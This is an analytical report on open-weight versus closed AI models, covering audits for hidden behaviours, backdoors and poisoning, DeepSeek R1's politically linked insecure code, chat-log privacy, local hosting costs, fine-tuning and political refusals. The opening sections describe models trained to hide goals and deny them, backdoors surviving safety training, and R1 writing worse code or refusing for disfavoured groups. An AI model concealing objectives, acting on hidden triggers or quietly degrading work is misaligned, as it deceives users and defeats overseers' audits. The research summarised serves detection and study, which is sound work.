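Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

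With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many different openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Tools that read or changed the model's internal numbers raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the hardest. One such tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

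Later studies also found that access to internal numbers helps less than one might expect. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) examined 108 poisoned models and found that reading the internal numbers didn't improve an audit that compared only each model's outputs with the original's. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the benefit depends on the fault. All three internal tools helped the auditing agent identify a planted racial bias, but one made it worse at identifying a bias about age.

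Two of these methods need more access than an ordinary API usually gives. The best tool in *AuditBench* requires the model to continue plain text, which closed chat services usually don't allow. The method in *Localize-and-Detect* requires the probability of each possible next token, and the original model from before fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights of both models has this access, but a closed developer could also offer it through an API without publishing the weights.

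Auditors with full access had their clearest success in an Anthropic exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025. Three teams with the weights and the training data discovered a model's hidden objective, and a fourth team with only API access did not. The three teams found much of their evidence in the training data, though, so the exercise doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped.

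Knowing what to look for can matter as much as access. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when talking to users who already held extreme views. Auditors tried five standard techniques, none of which involved reading the models' internal numbers. They never detected the loyalty when they knew only that a model might have one, or when they also knew which users would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name but not which users would trigger the loyalty, they detected it in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and the technique. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out poisoned examples, though less precisely as the share of ordinary data grew. This is an argument for publishing training data, which most developers of open-weight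 models don't do.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek R1

Outsiders have also found a fault, probably not a planted one, in a widely used model. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek R1, adding irrelevant details about the customer such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". It tried 121 combinations of details and sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 requests in all. Another language model graded the code, and its judgments of whether code was vulnerable were 91% accurate on a sample of 85 responses that a person had also graded.

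Without the added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. A Western open model did so 16% of the time in the same test, according to Lawfare. R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

That one comparison is weaker than it looks. Each combination produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. Among 120 comparisons, one or two differences this large could arise by chance. The more convincing evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects for the Chinese government, each led to less secure code.

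CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused the result. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could also read R1's reasoning, which showed that it sometimes planned the program in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate names such as Falun Gong with bad things, and that this association affected its code.

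CrowdStrike found the fault by testing for a political bias it already suspected, using thousands of prompts, not by examining the weights. It acknowledges that such biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Nobody may have thought to test for a less predictable fault, such as R1 writing worse code for beekeepers.

### After someone finds a fault

A software maintainer can usually fix a fault by changing a few lines of code. Zingg and colleagues argue that models have no repair as easy and reliable. Further training may remove a behaviour, but sometimes it only makes the behaviour harder to detect. The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agent models survived several kinds of safety training.

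Finding where a model recognises a trigger may not be enough either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models that switched to French or German when given a trigger. Some patterns in the models' internal numbers revealed the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns stopped the switch. A targeted repair may therefore be possible once someone understands the mechanism, at least for a backdoor this simple. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without whatever caused the fault, but developers can't afford to retrain a large model for every fault.

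The developer of a closed model has the same difficulty repairing its weights, but it can filter the model's answers or withdraw the model the same day. DeepSeek can do neither for the copies of R1 on other people's machines, and a correction might not work on copies that users have modified. But because the old copies remain available, anyone who doubts CrowdStrike's result can still test the same model.

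The fault had also spread before CrowdStrike reported it. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, showed much the same biases, often more strongly. Correcting R1 would not correct that model. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few base models, one flaw can make them all fail. But the Llama model picked up the biases from R1's answers rather than from R1's weights, so a model distilled from a closed one could inherit faults in the same way. Weaknesses that researchers find in open-weight models can also carry over to closed ones, so closed developers can learn from these findings, but attackers can use them too.

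### What is left of the many-eyes argument

Zingg and colleagues conclude that publishing weights and data does little to help people detect poisoned models. They think openness currently favours attackers who want harmful answers from a model, because developers can't reliably repair it and attackers can keep using the faulty version.

The strongest reply to Zingg and colleagues is that they mainly compare open models with open-source software, whereas a buyer has to choose between an open model and a closed one. They acknowledge that users of a closed model can only send it prompts, and have to trust the developer even about which model is answering. Users with the weights can run the same tests and several others, and they know that the model they tested is the one they are using. Zingg and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what people know about the weaknesses of language models,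 including closed ones, came from research on open weights. Nearly all the detection experiments since 2025 used Llama, Qwen or other open-weight models, so even the evidence that hidden faults are hard to find depends largely on open weights.

This reply is convincing for faults that harm the model's own users, but it doesn't answer the objection about misuse.

More testers still help find problems in models, provided they have different suspicions. A thousand people running the same benchmark would not have found what CrowdStrike found. But the experiments give little reason to expect people to come across a well-hidden backdoor by inspecting the weights, and there are no published results for any of the scanners on a model as large as R1. Raymond's promise that the fix will be obvious to someone mostly fails, because even people who know exactly what a model does wrong may not be able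 to make it stop.

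## Tests of models run on the user's own hardware

One argument for open weights is that they give users privacy, even users who don't understand the weights. Someone who runs a model on their own computer sends no prompts to a provider, so no provider can store them, leak them or hand them to a court. In 2025, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that its users had deleted.

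### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted records of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. In January 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI gave no clear answer. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she told the company to keep all the output it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

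Lightcap (2025) writes in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that the order covered OpenAI's free and individual paid plans, its Team plan for businesses and ordinary API traffic. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, it still held some data from April to September because the publishers wanted it kept.

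The publishers also asked for older chats, and the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million of them. OpenAI had sampled these at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). A district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives Wang's reasons for thinking users' privacy was safe enough: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the publishers could use what remained. These safeguards give users a good deal of protection, but someone who has described a rare illness or a quarrel at work may be recognisable without a name.

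Individual chats have also been used in court cases. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) describes a Washington Post count of at least 12 US cases in two years that used chatbot conversations. That is very few for a technology with over a billion users, although the Post could only count the cases it found. In August 2026, OpenAI argued in another lawsuit that its terms expressly tell users it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes the passage).

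Running a model locally protects its user only against the provider's actions. A court can still order a person to hand over chats saved on a laptop, and a thief can take the laptop. A small clinic may well secure its server less carefully than OpenAI secures its own. Local software can also send data out, for example when a model searches the web to answer a question. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records also has to protect the new weights, because models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them.

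### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model needs is roughly its number of weights times the bytes used for each. Compressing a model with 8 billion weights from two bytes per weight to half a byte (4 bits) therefore shrinks it from 16 GB to 4 GB. An ordinary laptop can hold that plus the memory needed for the conversation. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take about 1.4 terabytes, but the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, partly because the 4-bit format also stores scaling factors. Twenty-five computers with 64 GB each would have just enough memory to hold it, and it would run very slowly on them, if at all.

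K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different weights. DeepSeek R1, which works similarly, needs about 335 GB of memory when each weight is stored in 4 bits. So people who said they were running "DeepSeek" on a laptop in 2025 were using one of the small Qwen or Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

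Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for K3. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, puts their price at more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a home's electricity supply can deliver. K3 can run on fewer chips. NVIDIA (2026) tested it on eight GB300 chips, and a user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model that they had run it on two servers with a total of 16 older H200 chips. That system generated 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests, or fewer than three for each.

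If those two servers cost $50 an hour to rent, a million tokens would cost about $94, whereas Moonshot charges $15. This somewhat overstates the cost of private hosting, because total speed was still rising at 54 requests and newer chips handle K3's number format much better. Individuals can run small models, but the comparison suggests that running a model this large privately takes an institution with a server room and staff to maintain it.

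### How many everyday questions a local model can answer

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested more than 20 local models on about a million questions. Half were real prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning problems, with two smaller sets of exam questions. "Local" meant that a model used at most 20 billion weights per token. These were the average scores of four of them across the four sets:

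| Model | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 GB | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 GB | 60.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 GB | 71.4% |

The best of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, needs far more memory than most people's computers have. A typical laptop can run the 8-billion-weight model.

The paper's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%. This is the share of questions that at least one of the local models answered well, so it assumes that each question always goes to the right model. If three models each answer 60% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, at least one of them will be right 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, of the time, but a user who can't tell which one is right gains little from this. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge the effect. It let the local models beat the best of three closed frontier models on the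 reasoning and exam questions, because there were many more local models to choose from. The 71% for a single model is closer to what a user would experience.

The best local model got 88.9% on the ChatGPT prompts and 64.9% on the reasoning problems. For the ChatGPT prompts, another AI model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that was weaker than the best closed ones. The 88.9% therefore doesn't show how often local answers would satisfy someone used to a frontier model. The prompts also came from people who had agreed to let researchers collect their chats, and who may have avoided the private subjects for which a local model would be most useful.

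The trend is more encouraging for local use. The best local model scored 23.2% in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. Epoch AI also found that models run on consumer hardware can match frontier models from a year or less earlier. But people's demands have grown too. The study's main results cover single questions with single answers, whereas much of the paid use of AI is now agents that work through long tasks. The study's local models also had the most trouble with hard technical problems.

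Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose using a program called a router to send easy questions to a small local model and hard ones to a large model in a data centre. Some of them work at Together AI, which hosts open-weight models. In their simulation, a router that chose correctly 80% of the time cut costs by 59% and energy use by 64%. This would do less for privacy, because the router sorts questions by difficulty, and the hard ones it sends to the data centre can be the most sensitive. A lawyer would want to sort by confidentiality instead, and accept worse answers to some hard questions.

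### A comparison on prescriptions

Hospitals are the usual example of an institution that needs private AI. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) compared three open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 100 invented patients. Each model read a patient's details and a proposed prescription for one of five common drugs, then classified the prescription as suitable or risky. The researchers repeated the test with passages from the drug's official prescribing information added to the prompt.

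The table gives the share of patients each model judged correctly. The "balanced" columns average each model's success rate on the suitable prescriptions with its rate on the risky ones.

| Model | Accuracy, no passages | Accuracy, with passages | Balanced, no passages | Balanced, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 85% | 93% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82% | 90% | 78% | 82% |
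| Mistral Small 3.2 | 81% | 89% | 80% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 78% | 93% | 66% | 87% |

Without the passages, the open-weight models appear to do better than the others, but MedGemma's lead over GPT-5.6 Luna is only seven patients, and the margins of error overlap (77% to 91% for MedGemma, 69% to 85% for GPT-5.6 Luna). The published precision and recall also imply that 86 of the 100 patients had the same correct answer, presumably "risky". A program that always gave that answer would have scored 86%, higher than any of the four models without the passages.

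The balanced scores correct for this, and on them the closed model moves from last to first when given the passages. But the smaller group has only 14 patients, so the result for any one of them changes a balanced score by 3.6 percentage points. The test does show that giving a model the right document mattered more than which of these models was used. A hospital can supply documents to a local model just as well.

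A pharmacy student and an experienced clinician also rated 96 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The passages made every model's verdicts more accurate, but for two of the four models they lowered the ratings on all five qualities the reviewers scored, including safety.

The researchers ran all the open-weight models through online services, so they did not strictly test local use. MedGemma and Mistral Small would fit on a good desktop computer if compressed to 4 bits, but compression can reduce accuracy. The invented patients were also described in tidy lists of facts, while real notes are full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. A hospital choosing between a local and a closed model would learn more by testing both on a few hundred of its own notes, with the local model on the hardware it plans to use, and counting the errors that could harm patients.

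### When a private machine pays for itself

Some people also expect local models to save money. A $6,000 machine that replaced an API charging $0.50 per million tokens would pay for itself after 12 billion tokens (6,000/0.50 = 12,000 million). Reaching that total in three years would mean processing about 11 million tokens a day, or 127 every second without a break.

It would be hard for one machine to generate that much text. To produce a token, a computer has to read all the weights it uses from memory, so its top speed for one request is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. Apple's M4 Max, the local chip in much of the *Intelligence per Watt* study, reads 546 GB a second, so with a 4 GB model it can generate at most about 136 tokens a second. To reach that total, the owner would have to run the chip at 93% of that limit, day and night, for three years.

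In practice the machine can do better than this, because it can serve several requests with each reading of the weights, and it processes prompts much faster than it generates answers. APIs charge for prompts too, so someone who feeds in long documents would break even sooner. Other costs delay the break-even point. A machine that draws 145 watts uses about $570 of electricity in three years at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and a technician who spends two hours a month on it at $50 an hour adds $3,600. These bring the total to about $10,200 and the break-even point to 20 billion tokens. A lower API price also raises the break-even point. At $0.23 per million tokens, the average that Nagle and Yue found for open-weight models in 2025, it takes 26 billion tokens to recover the cost of the hardware alone.

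The same calculation for K3, using the $2.4 million estimate and Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, gives 160 billion output tokens. To reach that total in three years, a hospital with 5,000 staff would need each of them to generate about 29,000 tokens a day.

Hosts are cheaper mainly because they share each chip among many customers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that a data-centre chip processing 64 requests at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as the same chip processing one. A private machine sits idle whenever its owner has nothing to ask. Most buyers are therefore paying extra for privacy. Someone who already owns a good laptop spends almost nothing extra to run a small model on it, but gets lower-quality answers.

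### Private access to closed models

Closed developers and cloud companies sell several kinds of privacy too:

| Arrangement | Where the prompt goes | What the user relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closed account | The developer's servers, which store it | A deletion policy that a court can override |
| No-retention contract | The developer's servers, which process it but don't store it | The developer keeping its promise |
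| Closed model in a private cloud | Servers that a cloud company runs for the customer | The cloud company's contract and security |
| Confidential computing | Servers that keep it encrypted in memory | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | The customer's own servers | The customer's security, and the licence |
| Open-weight model from a host | The host's servers | The host's contract and security |
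| Open-weight model on the user's machine | Nowhere else | The user's own security |

The 2025 order tested the no-retention contract in practice, and the contract protected customers because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. Enterprise customers were also protected, but less securely, since they relied on the court's clarification at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. Another judge might not have excluded them. No-retention customers still can't check that the provider stores nothing, and a future court could perhaps order a provider to start recording.

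In a private cloud, a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs a closed model on its own servers, and the model's developer typically doesn't see the prompts. A hospital that already keeps its patient records with one of these companies takes on little extra risk by using a model there.

Confidential computing is meant to keep a user's data private through hardware rather than the provider's promise. The chip encrypts the data in its memory, so the provider's staff can't read it, and signs a statement of exactly which software it is running. The user's device checks the statement before sending anything. Zingg and colleagues discuss the same technique as a way to prove how someone trained a model, and object that it only shifts trust from the developer to whoever vouches for the hardware, usually the chip maker. The objection also applies to running a model, but a chip maker has less reason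 than an AI company to want a customer's prompts, so the shift may still have some value.

Running a closed model on the customer's premises comes closest to what open weights offer. Google, for instance, sells Gemini for servers that customers keep in their own buildings and can disconnect from the internet. Prompts then stay as private as with an open-weight model. But the developer has to trust the customer not to copy the weights, so this option suits large organisations with a contract rather than the general public.

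An open-weight model used through a host's API is no more private than a closed one, and the host could receive the same kind of court order as OpenAI. This is easy to miss because some software associated with local models also connects to hosted ones. Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offered K3 only through the cloud when the weights came out, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Someone who needs a hosted model can at least choose a host in a country whose courts and privacy laws they trust.

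Large institutions can therefore negotiate for most of the privacy they need from closed models, but private individuals usually can't. The only customers exempt from the 2025 order were businesses, schools and universities, and people on free and individual plans couldn't opt out. For individuals, running a model on their own machine is the only arrangement in the table that doesn't depend on someone else's promise, and the model has to be small.

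## Tests of models adapted to a field, a language or a set of values

A model that fits on a laptop is weaker than a frontier model at most tasks, but its owner can train it further on one kind of work. Supporters of open weights say that a small model adapted this way can match a far larger one at that work, and that users can change a model's values as well as its skills.

### A small correction to a large model

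Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. The computer has to track how each weight is changing, which is why this takes so much more memory than running the model. The most popular cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Each layer of a model multiplies a list of numbers by large grids of weights. LoRA leaves each grid *W* as it was and learns a correction to it:

*W*′ = *W* + γ*BA*

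The constant γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights, and the user chooses a rank of 16. *A* then has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and reduces the layer's 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers. *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and turns those 16 numbers into 4,096 outputs. Training adjusts only 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as in *W*. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

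Across all of Llama 3.1 8B, a rank of 16 means training about 44 million numbers, which fit in a file of under 100 megabytes. A hospital could keep one copy of the model on a server and a small file for each department.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but fell behind when the examples held more information than LoRA's correction to the weights could store. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Each graded answer provides roughly one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 correction to Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million numbers. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so it has an interest in this result. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues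 (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the structure of the weights in very different ways, so two models that do equally well on the training task could behave differently on others.

### Small adapted models against large general ones

The largest reported gain is in writing code in FORM, a programming language that physicists use for very long algebraic calculations. Little FORM code exists for a general model to learn from. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights trained on 4,633 checked examples. This model beat a general open-weight model with 756 billion weights by more than 20 percentage points.

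The researchers tested no closed models, partly because of the cost. But the tests needed only 840 answers per model, which even at 5,000 tokens each would have cost about $126 at the $30 per million output tokens OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers also objected that closed models change without notice, which is a better reason, though dated versions partly solve that problem. It is therefore unclear whether a frontier model with the FORM manual in its prompt would have done as well.

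Tests that did include closed models found smaller advantages or none. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B much better at scoring critical-thinking essays, and the best fine-tuned model did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and came close to larger closed models. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested how well models judge suicide risk from Chinese group chats. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Fine-tuning raised the score of Llama 3 8B by 59.4 points and that of Gemma 2 9B by 40.0. The gains were this large because both models started with low scores. Llama's must have been below 41, since it could not end above 100. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap to the stronger closed systems, but scores still fell when the researchers removed the rest of the conversation.

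Languages with few speakers online are the other common case. *Ibom NLP* (2025) covers four Nigerian languages: Anaang, Efik, Ibibio and Oro. On one of its tests, the closed model GPT-4.1 scored 89.2 in English but averaged only 49.3 in these four. The best system overall was AfroXLMR-61L, a small open model that researchers had adapted to African languages and then fine-tuned for the task. But Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no training on the task, was competitive with models fine-tuned on more than 700 examples. Putting five examples in the prompt improved Gemini's results further but hardly helped GPT-4.1. Someone with only a hundred labelled sentences in Efik may therefore do better with Gemini than by fine-tuning a small model. Newer general models can also overtake an adapted one, since each generation may handle Efik better than the last.

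Adaptation can't do much where there is little text to learn from. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports on a Llama model with 1 billion weights that its researchers trained to translate 31 African languages. The average score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 2.3 to 17.6, which is a big improvement but usually still means a rough translation. Translation of Fon and Bambara improved little.

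Adaptation can also make a model worse. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) tested models as tutors for English speakers learning African languages. Models that other researchers had adapted to African languages did worse than the models they were adapted from. The study's researchers suspect a mismatch between the training and the task, because the adapted models had learned to work in African languages, partly from code, mathematics and synthetic text, while a tutor has to explain those languages in English.

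### When adaptation is worth the trouble

In all the successful cases, the general model's training data had included little on the subject, and the researchers had good examples of the exact task they later tested. The adapted African models in the tutoring test met only the first condition. Adaptation has less to add when the general model already handles the subject well, and a better general model can come out at any time.

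The benefit of adapting a model also depends on whether the missing knowledge fits in a prompt. In the prescription test by Alkaeed and colleagues, the medical model MedGemma lost its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna once both had passages from the drug's official information. Luna was also a weak model to compare against, since OpenAI offers it as the replacement for GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its range. For this task, a hospital that can look up the right page gains little from a model trained on medicine. The grammar of Ibibio or the habits of an experienced FORM programmer would be much harder to fit in a prompt.

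Nobody fine-tuned the closed models in these comparisons, so part of the small models' success came from the training examples rather than from open weights. A closed model trained on the same essays might have beaten them all, but customers can train one only if its developer sells fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning from closed developers

In 2025, OpenAI was selling two kinds of fine-tuning, according to McKay's *OpenAI Brings Reinforcement Fine-Tuning and GPT-4.1 Nano Fine-Tuning*. For GPT-4.1 nano, customers supplied examples of good answers. For the reasoning model o4-mini, they supplied a grader that scored the model's answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Customers could have used either kind for many of the tasks above without needing their own chips.

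OpenAI is now ending this fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October 2026, about 18 months after those base models came out. It recommends replacing them with newer models, which lack the customer's training.

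A customer in this position still has the training examples but has lost the model. With an open-weight model, the customer could keep running the old version while training a new one. Other companies, including Google, have sold fine-tuning of closed models, so OpenAI's exit doesn't eliminate the closed option. But it weakens the argument that an API can replace open weights for adaptation, because the largest seller of closed models has decided not to offer fine-tuning.

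OpenAI may have stopped because few customers wanted the service. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding agents, quotes Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, who calls the decision a strong signal that the average AI engineer doesn't want to fine-tune. Voss thinks a small elite of companies trains models more than ever, while everyone else leaves the model unchanged and improves the prompts, tools and tests around it. Voss's company sells monitoring tools, and neither Voss nor Tessl supports this opinion with usage figures. Still, it fits the prescription test, where supplying a document helped more than changing the model.

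### Who should decide what a model says

The argument about values starts from the defaults that every developer must choose, such as how its model responds to a request for a poem mocking a king or an opinion on a disputed border. No default would satisfy everyone, and when hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, the developer's choice affects far more people than a newspaper's editorial line does. A government that can pressure the developer can influence just as many people. Supporters of open weights conclude that no company or state should fix how every model responds, and that users should be able to change the defaults.

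Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) bases its argument for open weights on knowledge as well as power. It says that people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their models directly. The company says that all models, including its own, carry the assumptions of the people who trained them, and that open weights make those choices "inspectable and revisable." It publishes open-weight models and earns money when customers adapt them. It also concedes that releasing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe.

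"Revisable" is the better supported of the two adjectives. Nobody can identify a model's values or a backdoor by reading its weights. People find out what a model will say mainly by asking it, which they can also do with a closed model.

Developers of closed models can also let users change some defaults through instructions or settings, and the more they allow, the weaker this argument for open weights becomes. But the developer still decides which defaults users may change, and can be ordered to change that decision.

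### Refusals by origin and by openness

Models differ most clearly by country of origin. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% (ChatGLM) to 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The five American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time, whether they were open like Llama 2 or closed like GPT-4.

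Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Pan and Xu think these rules are an important cause of the gap, though their study can't prove it. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM refused least of the four, and the version tested predated the rules.

Counting refusals misses much of the censorship. One Chinese model answered a question about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, by describing him as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. For *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues collected about 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored but three other models treated as harmless. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the rest with a stock statement favourable to China. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*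 (2026) found that four Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, for instance by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A buyer who tests a model only in English could easily miss the deflection.

Closed American models also refuse political requests, and some do so more often when the target is an authoritarian government. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. Five of the places have laws against such criticism and enforce them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of those laws apply. Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports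 average refusal rates of 34% for the first group and 14% for the second. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Weights | Refusals, places without enforced laws | Refusals, places with enforced laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 4% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 1% | 30% |
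| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 0% | 0% |

For the places with enforced laws, the three open-weight models refused about 32% of requests on average, and the seven closed ones refused about 35%, a figure inferred from the overall average. Openness therefore made little difference to how the models behaved as released. The closed Grok 4 Fast was more likely than Llama to write a flyer against the Thai king.

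Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not violate Thailand's laws against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that it would not make flyers against any political leader, then made all five that the Oversight Board requested against Donald Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable and says it can't tell what caused the pattern. The developers may have intended some of it as protection, since carrying a protest flyer in Riyadh can be dangerous. But a user in Australia had no way to learn which rule applied or to switch it off.

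State influence also reaches closed models through their training data. Researchers found that Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%, according to Fortune's (2026) account of their paper in *Nature*. To test how such material affects a model, they needed one they could train further, so they used Meta's Llama 2.

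There is much less evidence on ordinary party politics. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) reports average bias scores of 0.21 to 0.24 for three closed American models. A small Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 0.25, barely more than Claude Opus. R1 scored highest, mainly because of its stock replies about China. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% for even-handedness, but Anthropic designed the test.

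Developers can also change a model's defaults without giving users any say. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia articles and found that GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. DeepSeek's models refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Most people would probably welcome OpenAI's change, but its next one could increase refusals.

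### Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek R1

The best-known attempt to revise a model's political defaults is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made from DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, used them to build a censorship detector, and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages that had triggered censorship. It then trained R1 on factual answers to such prompts.

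R1's censorship was in the weights, so moving the model to another company's servers would not have been enough to remove it. Naseh and colleagues and CrowdStrike both found censorship in the downloaded weights, and the Oversight Board found it in a copy on an American cloud service with the service's content filters turned off. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions about China differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while a copy hosted by Amazon gave answers much like theirs. The Amazon copy may have run with different settings, or the measure may have been too coarse.

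Perplexity reports in *R1 1776* that people and AI judges checked the new model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples, and that its mathematics and reasoning were as good as R1's. It calls the result "unbiased, accurate, and factual". Outside researchers have partly confirmed that the censorship is gone. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched for subjects that a 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776 would refuse to discuss. The researchers found no such censorship in the version as released, but refusals in line with the Chinese government's position came back when they compressed it to 8 bits per weight.

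This may have happened because the retraining changed many weights only slightly and the rounding undid some of those changes. People who run models at home usually compress them, so they may get back the defaults that Perplexity removed. Running a fixed set of test questions on the uncompressed model would not have revealed this.

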